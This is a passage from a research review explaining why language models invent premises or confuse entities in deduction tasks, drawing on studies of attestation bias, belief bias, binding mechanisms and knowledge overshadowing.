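The researchers also showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. When a model had labelled the hypothesis true, it was about twice as likely to wrongly accept the pair (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, because it favours statements attested in the training text.

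This result is only a correlation. A model that tends to agree with a certain sentence might both call it true and accept that it follows, for reasons unrelated to memory. Another experiment in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* is more convincing because it changed the names but not the logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any exporter and any food. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the real entailments with the original names. That fell to 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones, as in "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". The other two models also recognised fewer when the names were changed. The models had evidently used the original names to recall statements, even when they answered correctly.

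To measure this effect, the researchers separated the questions where relying on attestation would give the right answer from those where it would give the wrong one. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, and LLaMA scored 65.5 and 8.1. PaLM's gap was somewhat smaller, with scores of 79.1 and 31.5. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

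McKenna and colleagues found another bias that does not depend on remembering a particular statement. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and entailment often runs from the specific to the general. For example, someone who sprints also runs. A model could therefore do fairly well by accepting a hypothesis whenever its verb phrase is more common than the premise's. To test this, the researchers again used random premises, and they replaced names with labels such as "location X" so that the models could not recall facts about them. The three models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly judge that the premise entailed the hypothesis if the hypothesis was the more frequent statement. This would explain some invented rules, since the model in effect adds the rule "if the rarer statement holds, so does the more common one".

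LLaMA and PaLM had undergone only pretraining, so McKenna and colleagues trace both biases to that stage. However, *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models still showed the frequency bias, and that further training on collections of inference questions made it stronger. Those collections contain the same frequency pattern, so a model can improve its score by learning it.

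Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, repeated the random-premise test on newer models. They took the rate at which a model accepted hypotheses it considered true and subtracted the rate for hypotheses it did not consider true. They then tried two remedies, prompting for a chain of thought and training the model on 11,000 examples. About half of the examples were valid inferences about events that never happened, such as inferring "Steve Jobs died in London" from "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London".

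| Model | Bias (percentage points) | With chain of thought | After training on false but valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The training also improved accuracy on the original questions, so it had not just made the models less likely to answer that a conclusion follows. This supports the memory explanation, because the examples trained the models to draw conclusions that conflict with memorized information.

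### True conclusions and valid arguments

Psychologists have long known that people tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families for the same tendency, using 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and three terms). One valid example has a false conclusion: "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats."

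When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it correctly classified every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with a false one. For invalid arguments, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true. The average of these two gaps, called the "content effect", was 0.348, where 0 would mean that the truth of the conclusion made no difference. With a chain of thought, the effect fell to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

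They then examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for "invalid" verdicts from those for "valid" ones to get a direction that represented validity, and found a direction for truth in the same way. The validity direction was much more similar to the truth direction than to the directions for two unrelated concepts. Adding or subtracting the truth direction at certain late stages of processing reversed many of the models' verdicts on validity.

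This is the most direct evidence of a mechanism. It shows that an internal signal for truth can change a model's judgement about logic, although changing the signal artificially doesn't prove that it has the same effect in normal use. There is some correlational evidence that it does, since models in which the two directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't establish why models mix up the two concepts, but they conjecture that valid arguments in the training text usually have true premises, so models see too few valid arguments with false ones.

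It is also unclear how much a chain of thought helps. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought frequently inherited the bias of the direct answer. In one, the model accepted an invalid argument, apparently because birds are obviously not cows. The two findings can both be true, since writing out the steps may prevent most of these errors, while the chains of thought that still go wrong may justify the conclusion the model was already biased towards.

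*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy averaged 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. This gap ranged from under 2 points for the best models to 46.9 points. But half of the arguments used nonsense words, and the researchers grouped these with the unbelievable ones. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% where logic and belief "agreed" and 26% where they "conflicted", and would appear to have a 52-point bias even if beliefs had no effect on its answers. The large gaps may partly reflect a habit of answering "incorrect". The small gaps are easier to trust, and suggest that the strongest models of 2025 had largely overcome this bias on short syllogisms.

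In all these experiments, the model is asked only for a verdict, so the results don't show how it would justify one. If asked for a derivation, a model that accepts the conclusion about George Bush might cite his governorship from memory, which would count as an invented fact because the problem doesn't state it, or it might invent a rule about residents of Texas. Stored knowledge also can't explain every invention, because no training text states that Erin is kind, or that vertices 0 and 2 are joined in a randomly generated graph.

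### A familiar puzzle with different premises

A model may also have memorized a whole problem and its solution. If the prompt resembles a well-known puzzle, the model may reason from the puzzle's usual premises and overlook what the prompt has changed.

In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a head-on collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. *PHANTOM RECALL* includes a variant in which all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They can't collide head-on, so the answer is 0. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all answered 3/4. One response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which replaced the premise in the prompt with the familiar one.

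*PHANTOM RECALL* uses 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with altered details and different answers. The paper describes accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect. Six commercial models scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3) on the variants, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%.

These failures fit the memory explanation, but the scores alone don't establish it. Some of the variants are oddly worded, and a person might also take "randomly pick the clockwise direction" for a mistake. Others have trivial answers, such as a puzzle about measuring four litres in which one jug already holds four litres. A model could get that wrong simply by treating it as a puzzle that needs some work. The researchers' classification of errors doesn't show whether the models recalled solutions, because it has no category for that. In 50 derivations by five smaller open models,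 "unsupported assumptions" made up 21–23% of the faulty starting points, but those assumptions need not have come from memory.

A stronger test would present each variant both in the familiar wording and in a new scenario with the same premises. For example, the ants could become three trains that all travel clockwise around a loop. If the models were recalling the classic puzzle, they should make fewer errors on the new version.

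Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) altered puzzles on a larger scale in *HardcoreLogic*, which contains more than 5,000 puzzles from ten logic games. They made some puzzles more complex, gave others unusual elements, and made others unsolvable. Reasoning models that had earned top scores on existing tests did much worse, and the researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on memorised patterns. However, they also found that greater complexity was the main source of difficulty, and this would make a puzzle harder even for a solver with no memory of the usual version. The models also struggled with small rule changes that did not necessarily make a puzzle harder, which is better evidence that they rely on memory.

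### Facts that a rule needs

Some invented facts fill a gap in the model's derivation. A rule with two conditions can't be applied if the premises supply only one, but a model that has started to apply it may state the other condition as if it were a premise.

Yuan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Is Large Language Model Good at Triple Set Prediction?*, describe a case that looks like this. Their data consisted of family relations among 2,378 people, with codes in place of names. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o portions of these data and a rule, and asked them to infer missing relations. One rule was that X is the nephew of Y if X is the son of Z and Z is the brother of Y.

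Suppose the data include the fact that Tom is Paul's son but don't identify any sibling of Paul. The rule for inferring a nephew can't apply because its second condition is missing. If the model adds "Paul is Mark's brother", it can conclude that Tom is Mark's nephew. The inference is valid, but it rests on an invented fact. In the case Yuan and colleagues describe, the model used one "son of" relation and two "brother of" relations that were not in the data.

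Overall, GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed an average of 3,403 relations per run, of which 96 were correct. GPT-4o proposed 1,276, of which 179 were correct. These figures do not give a rate of invention, because the researchers counted any relation outside their test set as wrong and the rules had exceptions in the data. The nephew rule, for example, held only 77% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model may have had trouble with relational data, with people identified only by codes, or with the number of facts. They found that the model invented fewer relations when the prompt included only those relevant to the rule, which supports the last of these explanations. They do not propose that the model was filling gaps. If that were the only cause, removing irrelevant facts should have made no difference, because it leaves the gaps unchanged. Gap filling could still explain the remaining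 inventions. To test this, one could check whether invented relations complete a rule more often than expected by chance.

Gap filling would also explain why DeepSeek-R1's wrong paths often combined an overlooked edge with an invented one.

### Problems with a premise removed

Researchers can create a gap deliberately by deleting a premise. For example, if James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. Without the sprint length, nobody can calculate the distance, and the right response is to say that the length is missing.

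In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 school-level word problems and one necessary premise from each problem in a smaller competition set. They counted a model as abstaining if it identified the missing information and then either asked for it or declined to answer.

| Model | Abstained on school problems | Abstained on competition problems |
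|---|---|---|
| o1 | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3.8% |

Apart from o1, the reasoning models in the table abstained less than the general ones and wrote much more. DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens on the complete school problems to 3,246 on the incomplete ones.

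Another set paired each text with a question from a different problem, such as a story about cookies followed by a question about pencils. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3% of these and GPT-4o on 96.3%. Gap filling could explain this contrast, since a model can supply one missing number to complete a calculation but has no calculation to complete when the text and question don't match. The contrast could be explained equally well by a mismatched question being much easier to notice than a missing number.

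Abstention measures invention only indirectly. A model that does not abstain may have made up a length for the sprint, but it may also have reused another number from the text or ignored the missing quantity. It may also have written "assuming each sprint is 100 metres", which is a stated assumption and not an invented fact. To measure invention directly, someone would have to read the answers and record where the missing number came from and whether the model presented it as given.

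Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed early on that something was missing but did not commit to that judgement. They kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) likewise found that in about 20% of failures on problems with missing premises, the models recognised that they needed to ask for information but didn't ask. It is unclear why they answered anyway.

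### Rewards for answering

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of training and testing models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model has worked on a problem and is unsure whether the premises settle it. It gives a 40% chance that a premise is missing. If none is missing, its best guess has an even chance of being right. The guess is therefore right with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and wrong with probability 0.7. Which response has the higher expected score depends on the marking:

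| Marking scheme | Expected score for guessing | Expected score for "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, –1 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining | 0.3 – 0.7 = –0.4 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, including "cannot be determined" when that is correct | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Only the first scheme favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each test and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose three. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.75 – 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as from abstaining, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above 75%.

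Their argument is mainly about factual questions, but it also applies to deduction. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the model is typically rewarded when its final answer matches a known one. If every training problem has an answer, "cannot be determined" is never rewarded. The reward also reinforces the text before the answer, which can include an invented premise if the derivation happened to end correctly.

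*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) compared the same models before and after this kind of training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable maths problems before the training and 8% after it. Refusals also fell substantially in the other three models tested, and on two other sets of unanswerable questions, one of them factual.

This is better evidence than a comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4o, which differ in many ways besides their training method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The training could also have taught the models a format in which every response ends with an answer, and that alone would reduce refusals. Qwen already failed to refuse 70% of the time before the training, so most of the problem had some other source. Like Fan and colleagues' study, the experiment counts refusals, not invented premises.

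In Fan and colleagues' results, the version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs abstained much less than the ordinary version, so a model can apparently learn to abstain less by imitation, without being rewarded for it directly. But o1 abstained more than any other model in the table, so reasoning training doesn't have to make models worse at abstaining. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show what made the difference.

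The incentive argument may also resolve an apparent conflict with the results on complete problems, where reasoning models made fewer unsupported steps than general ones. Zheng and colleagues left out every problem whose answer was "unknown", so their test resembled the solvable problems that developers train these models on. Such training could make models invent less when the premises determine the answer and more when they don't. A direct test would count unsupported steps on both kinds of problem, before and after the training.

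### The model's own earlier text

Incentives are a poor explanation for the invented edges in colouring puzzles. The prompt offered "Impossible" as an acceptable answer, every puzzle had a definite answer, and inventing edges led models to the wrong answer. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest instead that models may fail to distinguish the prompt from their own chain of thought.

A language model processes the prompt and its own reasoning as one continuous text. The prompt is reliable for the purposes of the puzzle, but the reasoning may contain slips, guesses and ideas that the model has rejected. For example, a model exploring a graph colouring might write "if 0 and 2 were joined, this would fail" and, several hundred words later, treat the edge between 0 and 2 as one that the prompt listed. Heyman and Zylberberg propose marking every token as either prompt or reasoning, much as models already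 receive information about each token's position. They did not test this and note that some models may already have such a feature.

To test this explanation, researchers could take an unfinished chain of thought, insert a sentence that considers and rejects an unlisted edge, and let the model continue. As a control, they would instead insert a sentence of the same length that mentions only listed edges. If the explanation is right, the model should later assert the unlisted edge more often after the first sentence than after the control.

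Another test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same puzzles, one with the markers and one without. The copy trained with markers should invent fewer edges, and the improvement should be greatest for edges that had appeared earlier in its own reasoning.

An easier check would use the responses that Heyman and Zylberberg have already published. For the models that exposed their chains of thought, researchers could check whether each invented edge first appeared as a guess or a supposition. If it did, that would support the explanation. If the model stated the edge as fact when first mentioning it, confusion with earlier text could not be the cause, although it might explain why the model kept using the edge.

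The explanation also gives no obvious reason why the invented edges tend to connect the last-listed vertices, a pattern that appeared in the larger puzzles too. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may represent entities late in a sequence less distinctly and so mix them up more easily. If so, some of the invented edges would be cases of entity confusion.

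## Why do models confuse similar entities?

To decide whether Erin is trusted, a model has to keep the premises about her apart from those about Eric. Researchers use "binding" to mean the internal link between an attribute in a text and the entity it belongs to. If that link fails, the model can confuse the entities.

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, have learned a good deal about how binding works, but most of their experiments vary the number and order of entities in a text, not how similar they are.

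### Three ways to look up a pair

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, use the example "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". A model reads this as a sequence of tokens and updates each token's activations (its internal state) layer by layer. If the next sentence is "What does Ann love?", the model could get from "Ann" to "pie" in three ways:

1. **By position.** Ann belongs to the second pair, so the model looks up the food in the second pair.
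2. **By the paired word.** The model looks for the food whose internal state records that it goes with "Ann". The researchers call this the lexical mechanism.
3. **By a direct pointer.** The model first retrieves a pointer to the word "pie" itself and then follows it. They call this the reflexive mechanism.

The model needs the pointer, which leads back to "Ann", to answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" A token's state can't draw on later tokens, and "Ann" comes before "pie", so the state for "Ann" can't record what she loves. The lexical mechanism therefore can't answer the question.

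Normally, all the mechanisms lead to the same word. To tell them apart, the researchers ran a model on two prompts:

- **Original:** Ann goes with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- **Altered:** Joe goes with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea. The question is what Ann loves.

They then copied the internal state of the last token from the altered run into the original run, at the layer just before the model looks up its answer. The model's new answer depends on what the copied state contained:

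| Content of the copied state | Matching part of the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| position: "second pair" | Joe loves jam | jam |
| paired word: "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| pointer: "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| nothing that affects the lookup | Tim loves tea | tea |

The answer "pie" was ambiguous because the copied state could have held either a pointer or the finished answer to the altered prompt. The researchers changed the altered prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at the same layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The earlier state must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

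### Blurred positions in long lists

Earlier studies had found that position explained models' answers well in texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups and tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the smallest Gemma model, position controlled the answer at the start and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated. The lexical and pointer signals each still favoured a single group.

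The researchers summarised this in a formula that gives every group *i* in the list a score:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ × N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*₂ × [*i* = *l*] + *w*₃ × [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups indicated by position, the paired word and the pointer, respectively. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width σ is greatest when *p* is in the middle of the list. Each term in square brackets equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers estimated the weights *w* from the model's responses. The model is more likely to answer with a group that has a higher score.

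The formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every group as equally likely.

According to the formula, when all three signals agree, the right group receives all three contributions, while its neighbours receive only a share of the bell curve. If the two sharp signals weaken, the model may pick a neighbour instead. This seems to happen in longer texts. In an experiment, adding filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, weakened the lexical signal, and the positional signal nearly vanished for most of the first half of the list.

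The experiment shows that models can confuse entities even when their names are not similar. The positional signal contains no information about names, so an error from this source would give Ann the food of whoever is next to her in the list. The experiment does not show how often models confuse neighbours in normal use, because the researchers deliberately made the signals conflict.

Studies of recall also find that models tend to return the wrong item from a text rather than invent one. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) examined about 15,000 errors that 54 models made when recalling one of several values presented in sequence. In less than 1% of the errors, the model gave a value that appeared nowhere in the sequence. In many of the others, it returned nothing or a value from the wrong place in the sequence.

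### The right pairing in the model's internal state

A model that gives Ann the wrong food may have lost the right pairing, or it may still hold the pairing but not use it. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tried to distinguish these cases in 16 small open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt assigned eight tasks to eight entities, continued with 64 random tokens, and ended with a question about one entity's task. The model had to answer immediately with a single word.

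For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the model's internal state. They trained it on one set of prompts, used a second set to choose the best layer to read from, and tested it on a third.

In the fourteen models that made enough errors for the main analysis, the probe still found the right task for about 32% of wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight tasks in the prompt. Its accuracy reached 65% for one model but was no better than chance for the weakest. So the models seem to have represented the right pairing in some of their failures, but probably not in most.

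A probe could do fairly well using only which tasks the prompt mentioned, or which came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each entity in turn. In 15 of the 16 models, the probe's prediction changed with the entity, so it depended on information about the particular pairing of entity and task.

The researchers then used the probe to correct the models. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they shifted the model's internal state away from the average state for the model's answer and towards the average for the probe's. This did not require knowing the right answer to the question. In a version with six tasks and 256 tokens of code-like text in between, it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The gains ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to 43 for Pythia-1.4B.

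A shift of the same size in a random direction repaired far fewer errors, so the direction mattered. The correction also made between 3% and 36% of the previously right answers wrong. It did not always transfer, repairing at most 19% of the errors when the researchers repeated the experiment with fixed settings on four other small models.

These results come from old or small models that had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest, got 98% of the questions right, which left too few errors to analyse. The study also counted any wrong task as an error, even one that didn't belong to another entity in the prompt, so the figures don't measure entity confusion alone.

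### How models learn to bind

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see what makes binding develop. In one task, a network read two name-attribute pairs and a query name, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and had to produce "tall". The inputs were actually arbitrary tokens, paired differently each time, so the network could not memorise which attribute went with which name.

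Earlier work found a mechanism in large models that gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract label. In effect, "Alice" and "friendly" get label 1, and "Bob" and "tall" get label 2. The labels don't depend on the words, so the mechanism should work for names and attributes the network has never seen together. To test whether the network uses this mechanism, the researchers swapped the labels inside it and counted how often the answer switched to the other attribute.

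The answer switched 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five words, and almost always with larger vocabularies. The rate also depended on the roles that words played in training. It was 100% when any word could serve as an entity or an attribute, but 44% when each word had appeared in only one of these roles. Architecture made no such difference, since a simpler network without attention (the component that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens) also reached 100%.

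Varied training data therefore seems to push networks towards general binding rather than shortcuts tied to particular words. The networks were tiny compared with commercial models, and each problem contained only two entities. Even so, the finding suggests that training models on texts where the same names appear in many different combinations could reduce entity confusion.

### Does resemblance itself cause confusion?

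Neither the binding studies nor *Legible Failures* compared similar names with dissimilar ones. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, ran the closest test in deduction. They took problems that needed six to nine steps and added copies of some of the facts and rules with the names changed. A problem about Teresa might also state that Zakai "attends gym or enjoys walking". The copies gave other people the same attributes as Teresa, but their names didn't resemble hers.

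These distractors had no steady effect on accuracy with a chain of thought, which varied between 80.3% and 84.0% as the proportion of duplicated facts rose from 20% to 100%. Adding facts and rules that formed irrelevant lines of argument did more harm, lowering accuracy from 83.0% to 77.0%.

If a model gave Teresa an attribute that belonged to Zakai, it could wrongly answer "true" or "false" to a question that the premises left open. But in the experiment with copied facts, the model correctly answered every question whose answer was "uncertain", at every level. This suggests that the extra people rarely misled it. However, its accuracy on the other questions was only 63–80%, so it may have answered "uncertain" whenever it failed to find a proof. The experiment also had no version without distractors, so it can't show whether the first few did any harm.

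One of Wang and colleagues' examples does look like entity confusion. In one problem with longer proofs, the question was whether Teresa was mournful, created a memorial garden and helped the community heal. GPT-5 answered "true" and claimed the premises explicitly stated that she creates a memorial garden "because she honors loved ones". The only premise about memorial gardens was "Amir expresses sorrow or creates memorial gardens".

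GPT-5 may have transferred the garden from the premise about Amir to Teresa. However, the question also mentioned Teresa and a memorial garden, and no premise mentioned honouring loved ones, so the model may instead have taken the garden from the question and invented the rest. As with Erin and Eric, deleting the premise about Amir would help to decide between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues classified 169 GPT-5 errors, but their categories don't show how often the model confused similar entities. Four language models acted as judges and attributed 17.8% of the errors to hallucination, which covered facts absent from the premises, and 76.3% to faulty reasoning, which included misinterpreted premises. If a model applied a fact about Amir to Teresa, the error could fit either category.

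#### Shared surnames

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, varied the names directly. They gave models 300 short records and a question such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", using characters from well-known fantasy novels. One record contained the answer, and the researchers changed the other 299:

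| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| same fictional world, different kind of fact | 100% | 100% |
| same sentence pattern, unrelated names | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| same sentence pattern, same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Both models did slightly better with a list of Baratheons (the last row) than with a list of unrelated names in the same sentence pattern. If similar names caused confusion, the last row should have the lowest scores. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name was still enough to identify the right record.

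The samples were small. Claude's lower score reflects four errors in 36 valid responses, compared with none in 32 for the shared surnames, and the researchers did not test this difference directly. The models may also have remembered some of the answers, because the characters are famous.

The researchers measured how similar two names were by dividing the number of three-letter sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. Pairs with a shared surname averaged 0.32. "Erin" and "Eric" score 0.33, because they share "eri" but not "rin" or "ric". But the two cases may not be equally confusing, because the first names "Stannis" and "Renly" are easy to tell apart, while "Erin" and "Eric" have no other part to distinguish them.

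Similar spelling may also matter less to a model than to a person. A model receives text as tokens rather than letters, and a common name is often a single token. "Erin" and "Eric" may therefore be two unrelated symbols to the model, although training could still give them similar internal states because people use the two names in similar ways.

Another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues appears to show a much stronger effect, but it is poor evidence of confusion because the model may have had no way to do better than guess. A small Gemma model had to find a secret code in a text with 50 other sentences. Accuracy was 100% when the others were unrelated, but fell to 67% when one of them was a decoy with the same wording and a different number, and to 33% when there were two decoys. If the sentences differed only in the number, nothing in the text showed which code was right. Guessing would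 then score 50% with one decoy and 33% with two, which is close to the actual results given that each figure rests on 15 trials.

#### Names as a way to tell entities apart

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested five small open models with distractors that varied in similarity to the target problem. Similar distractors lowered accuracy on maths problems and especially on analogies, where they suggested the wrong operation or rule. They did not lower accuracy on chains of statements about entities, such as "A becomes B, B transforms to C". The distractors in that task used similar kinds of entities, but the question named the ones that mattered.

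The same models' accuracy fell from 91.3% to 54.4% when the researchers replaced a stated element of the entity chains with one that had to be inferred from context, even though the right answer was still fully determined. This fits the idea that models rely heavily on explicit names and may be more likely to lose track of an entity when a text refers to it indirectly.

The number of competing entries matters too. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that each doubling of the interfering information before the target lowered retrieval accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, even when the researchers kept the total length of the text constant.

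Current evidence therefore supports other causes of confusion better than it supports similar names. Crowded lists, a shared sentence pattern and indirect references all seem to make errors more likely in at least some tasks. But none of these studies tested names as similar as Erin and Eric in a deduction problem. A direct test would change one name, for example from "Eric" to "Robert", and nothing else in the problem. If resemblance matters, the model should write "Erin is kind" more often when the other name is "Eric".

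### Why invented edges involve the last vertices

In the graph-colouring puzzles, the models' errors followed a consistent pattern. Heyman and Zylberberg found that when vertices were numbered 0 to 7, models generally invented the edge between 6 and 7 most often, followed by 5–6 and, to a lesser extent, 5–7. In the version about friends, the most common invented edge joined George to Heather, followed by those joining Fran to George and Fran to Heather. With 12 vertices, the most common was 10–11, or Kathy and Larry in the friends version. Every edge was about equally likely to be missing from the puzzles, so the pattern must come from the models or the way the prompts presented the edges.

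Similar names can't explain the confusion, since "George" and "Heather" have little in common. Closeness in value doesn't seem to explain why models confuse 6 and 7 either, since 0 and 1 are just as close. The pattern also seems to conflict with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the positional signal is sharp at the end of a list and blurred in the middle. But the blurring they found may not apply here, because each entity in their texts appeared in a single group, whereas each vertex in a colouring puzzle can appear in many edges throughout the list.

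Heyman and Zylberberg's suggestion that models mix up later entities could explain the pattern. For example, if the list contains 5–7 and the model mistakes 5 for 6, it will produce the edge 6–7. The published responses could help test this. If the suggestion is right, then among puzzles with the same number of edges, models should invent 6–7 more often when the list contains 5–7 than when it doesn't.

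Another possible explanation is the order of the edges. The example prompts list all the edges from vertex 0 to higher-numbered vertices, then those from vertex 1, and so on. Omitting 0–4 leaves a gap between 0–3 and 0–5, but omitting 6–7 only makes the list end earlier, with no entry starting with 6. This absence may be harder for a model to detect. Shuffling the edges without renumbering the vertices would show whether the order is responsible. If models still favoured 6–7, the cause would have to be the vertices themselves.

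### Better-known entities in stored knowledge

A model can also confuse an entity in the prompt with one it learned about in training. If a problem concerns an obscure politician who shares a name with a famous one, the model may add a fact about the famous politician.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) called a related effect "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question contains several conditions, the model may respond to the one that dominated its training data and neglect the others. The answer merges two facts into a false one, which can happen even if every statement in the training data is true.

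In a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. Its lead author is Yi Tay, but the model answered Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The words "scaling laws" apparently outweighed the rest of the title.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial data with two groups of statements that shared most of their tokens. Their example pairs a common phrase, "Happy New Year", with a rare one, "Happy Groundhog Day". Overshadowing has occurred if the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The measure, R, is the probability of this error divided by the probability that the model correctly completes "Happy New" with "Year". If those probabilities were 45% and 90%, R would be 0.5.

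R rose with the logarithm of three quantities. The first was how much more often the common statements appeared in training, from twice to 100 times as often. The second was the length of the whole prompt relative to the part that distinguished the rare statement. The third was the size of the model. For the first quantity, called P, the law is:

R = α × log(*P* / *P*c)

where α and *P*c are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. The researchers then used the laws to predict error rates in models that they had trained further on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8%.

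These experiments support popularity as a cause, because the researchers controlled how often each statement appeared. They are weaker evidence that larger commercial models confuse entities more often, because the training data were tiny and artificial. The examples from commercial models are also single cases, and outsiders can't check what those models were trained on.

Resemblance may matter more when a model recalls entities from memory than when it reads about them in a text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) examined references to scientific papers that a model had generated from memory. When several papers had the same lead author and nearly identical titles, the model mixed up their details and produced references to papers that don't exist. These papers were all highly cited, so obscurity could not explain the errors. The papers also had similar content,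 so this observation is not a controlled test of the effect of shared authors and similar titles.

Similarity can also affect whether a model follows the prompt or its memory. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes tests in which the text contradicted an answer the model remembered. The more similar the two answers were in meaning, the more often the models gave the remembered one. The largest model, Pythia-6.9B, did so in almost 45% of the cases with the most similar answers. In a deduction problem, an error like this would replace a premise with a fact from training.

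### Recognising a known name

Models have some ability to tell familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into simpler features. They first asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

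The researchers found one feature that was active mainly for known entities and another that was active mainly for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the first, while the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second. So a small change to a famous name can make a model treat it as unfamiliar.

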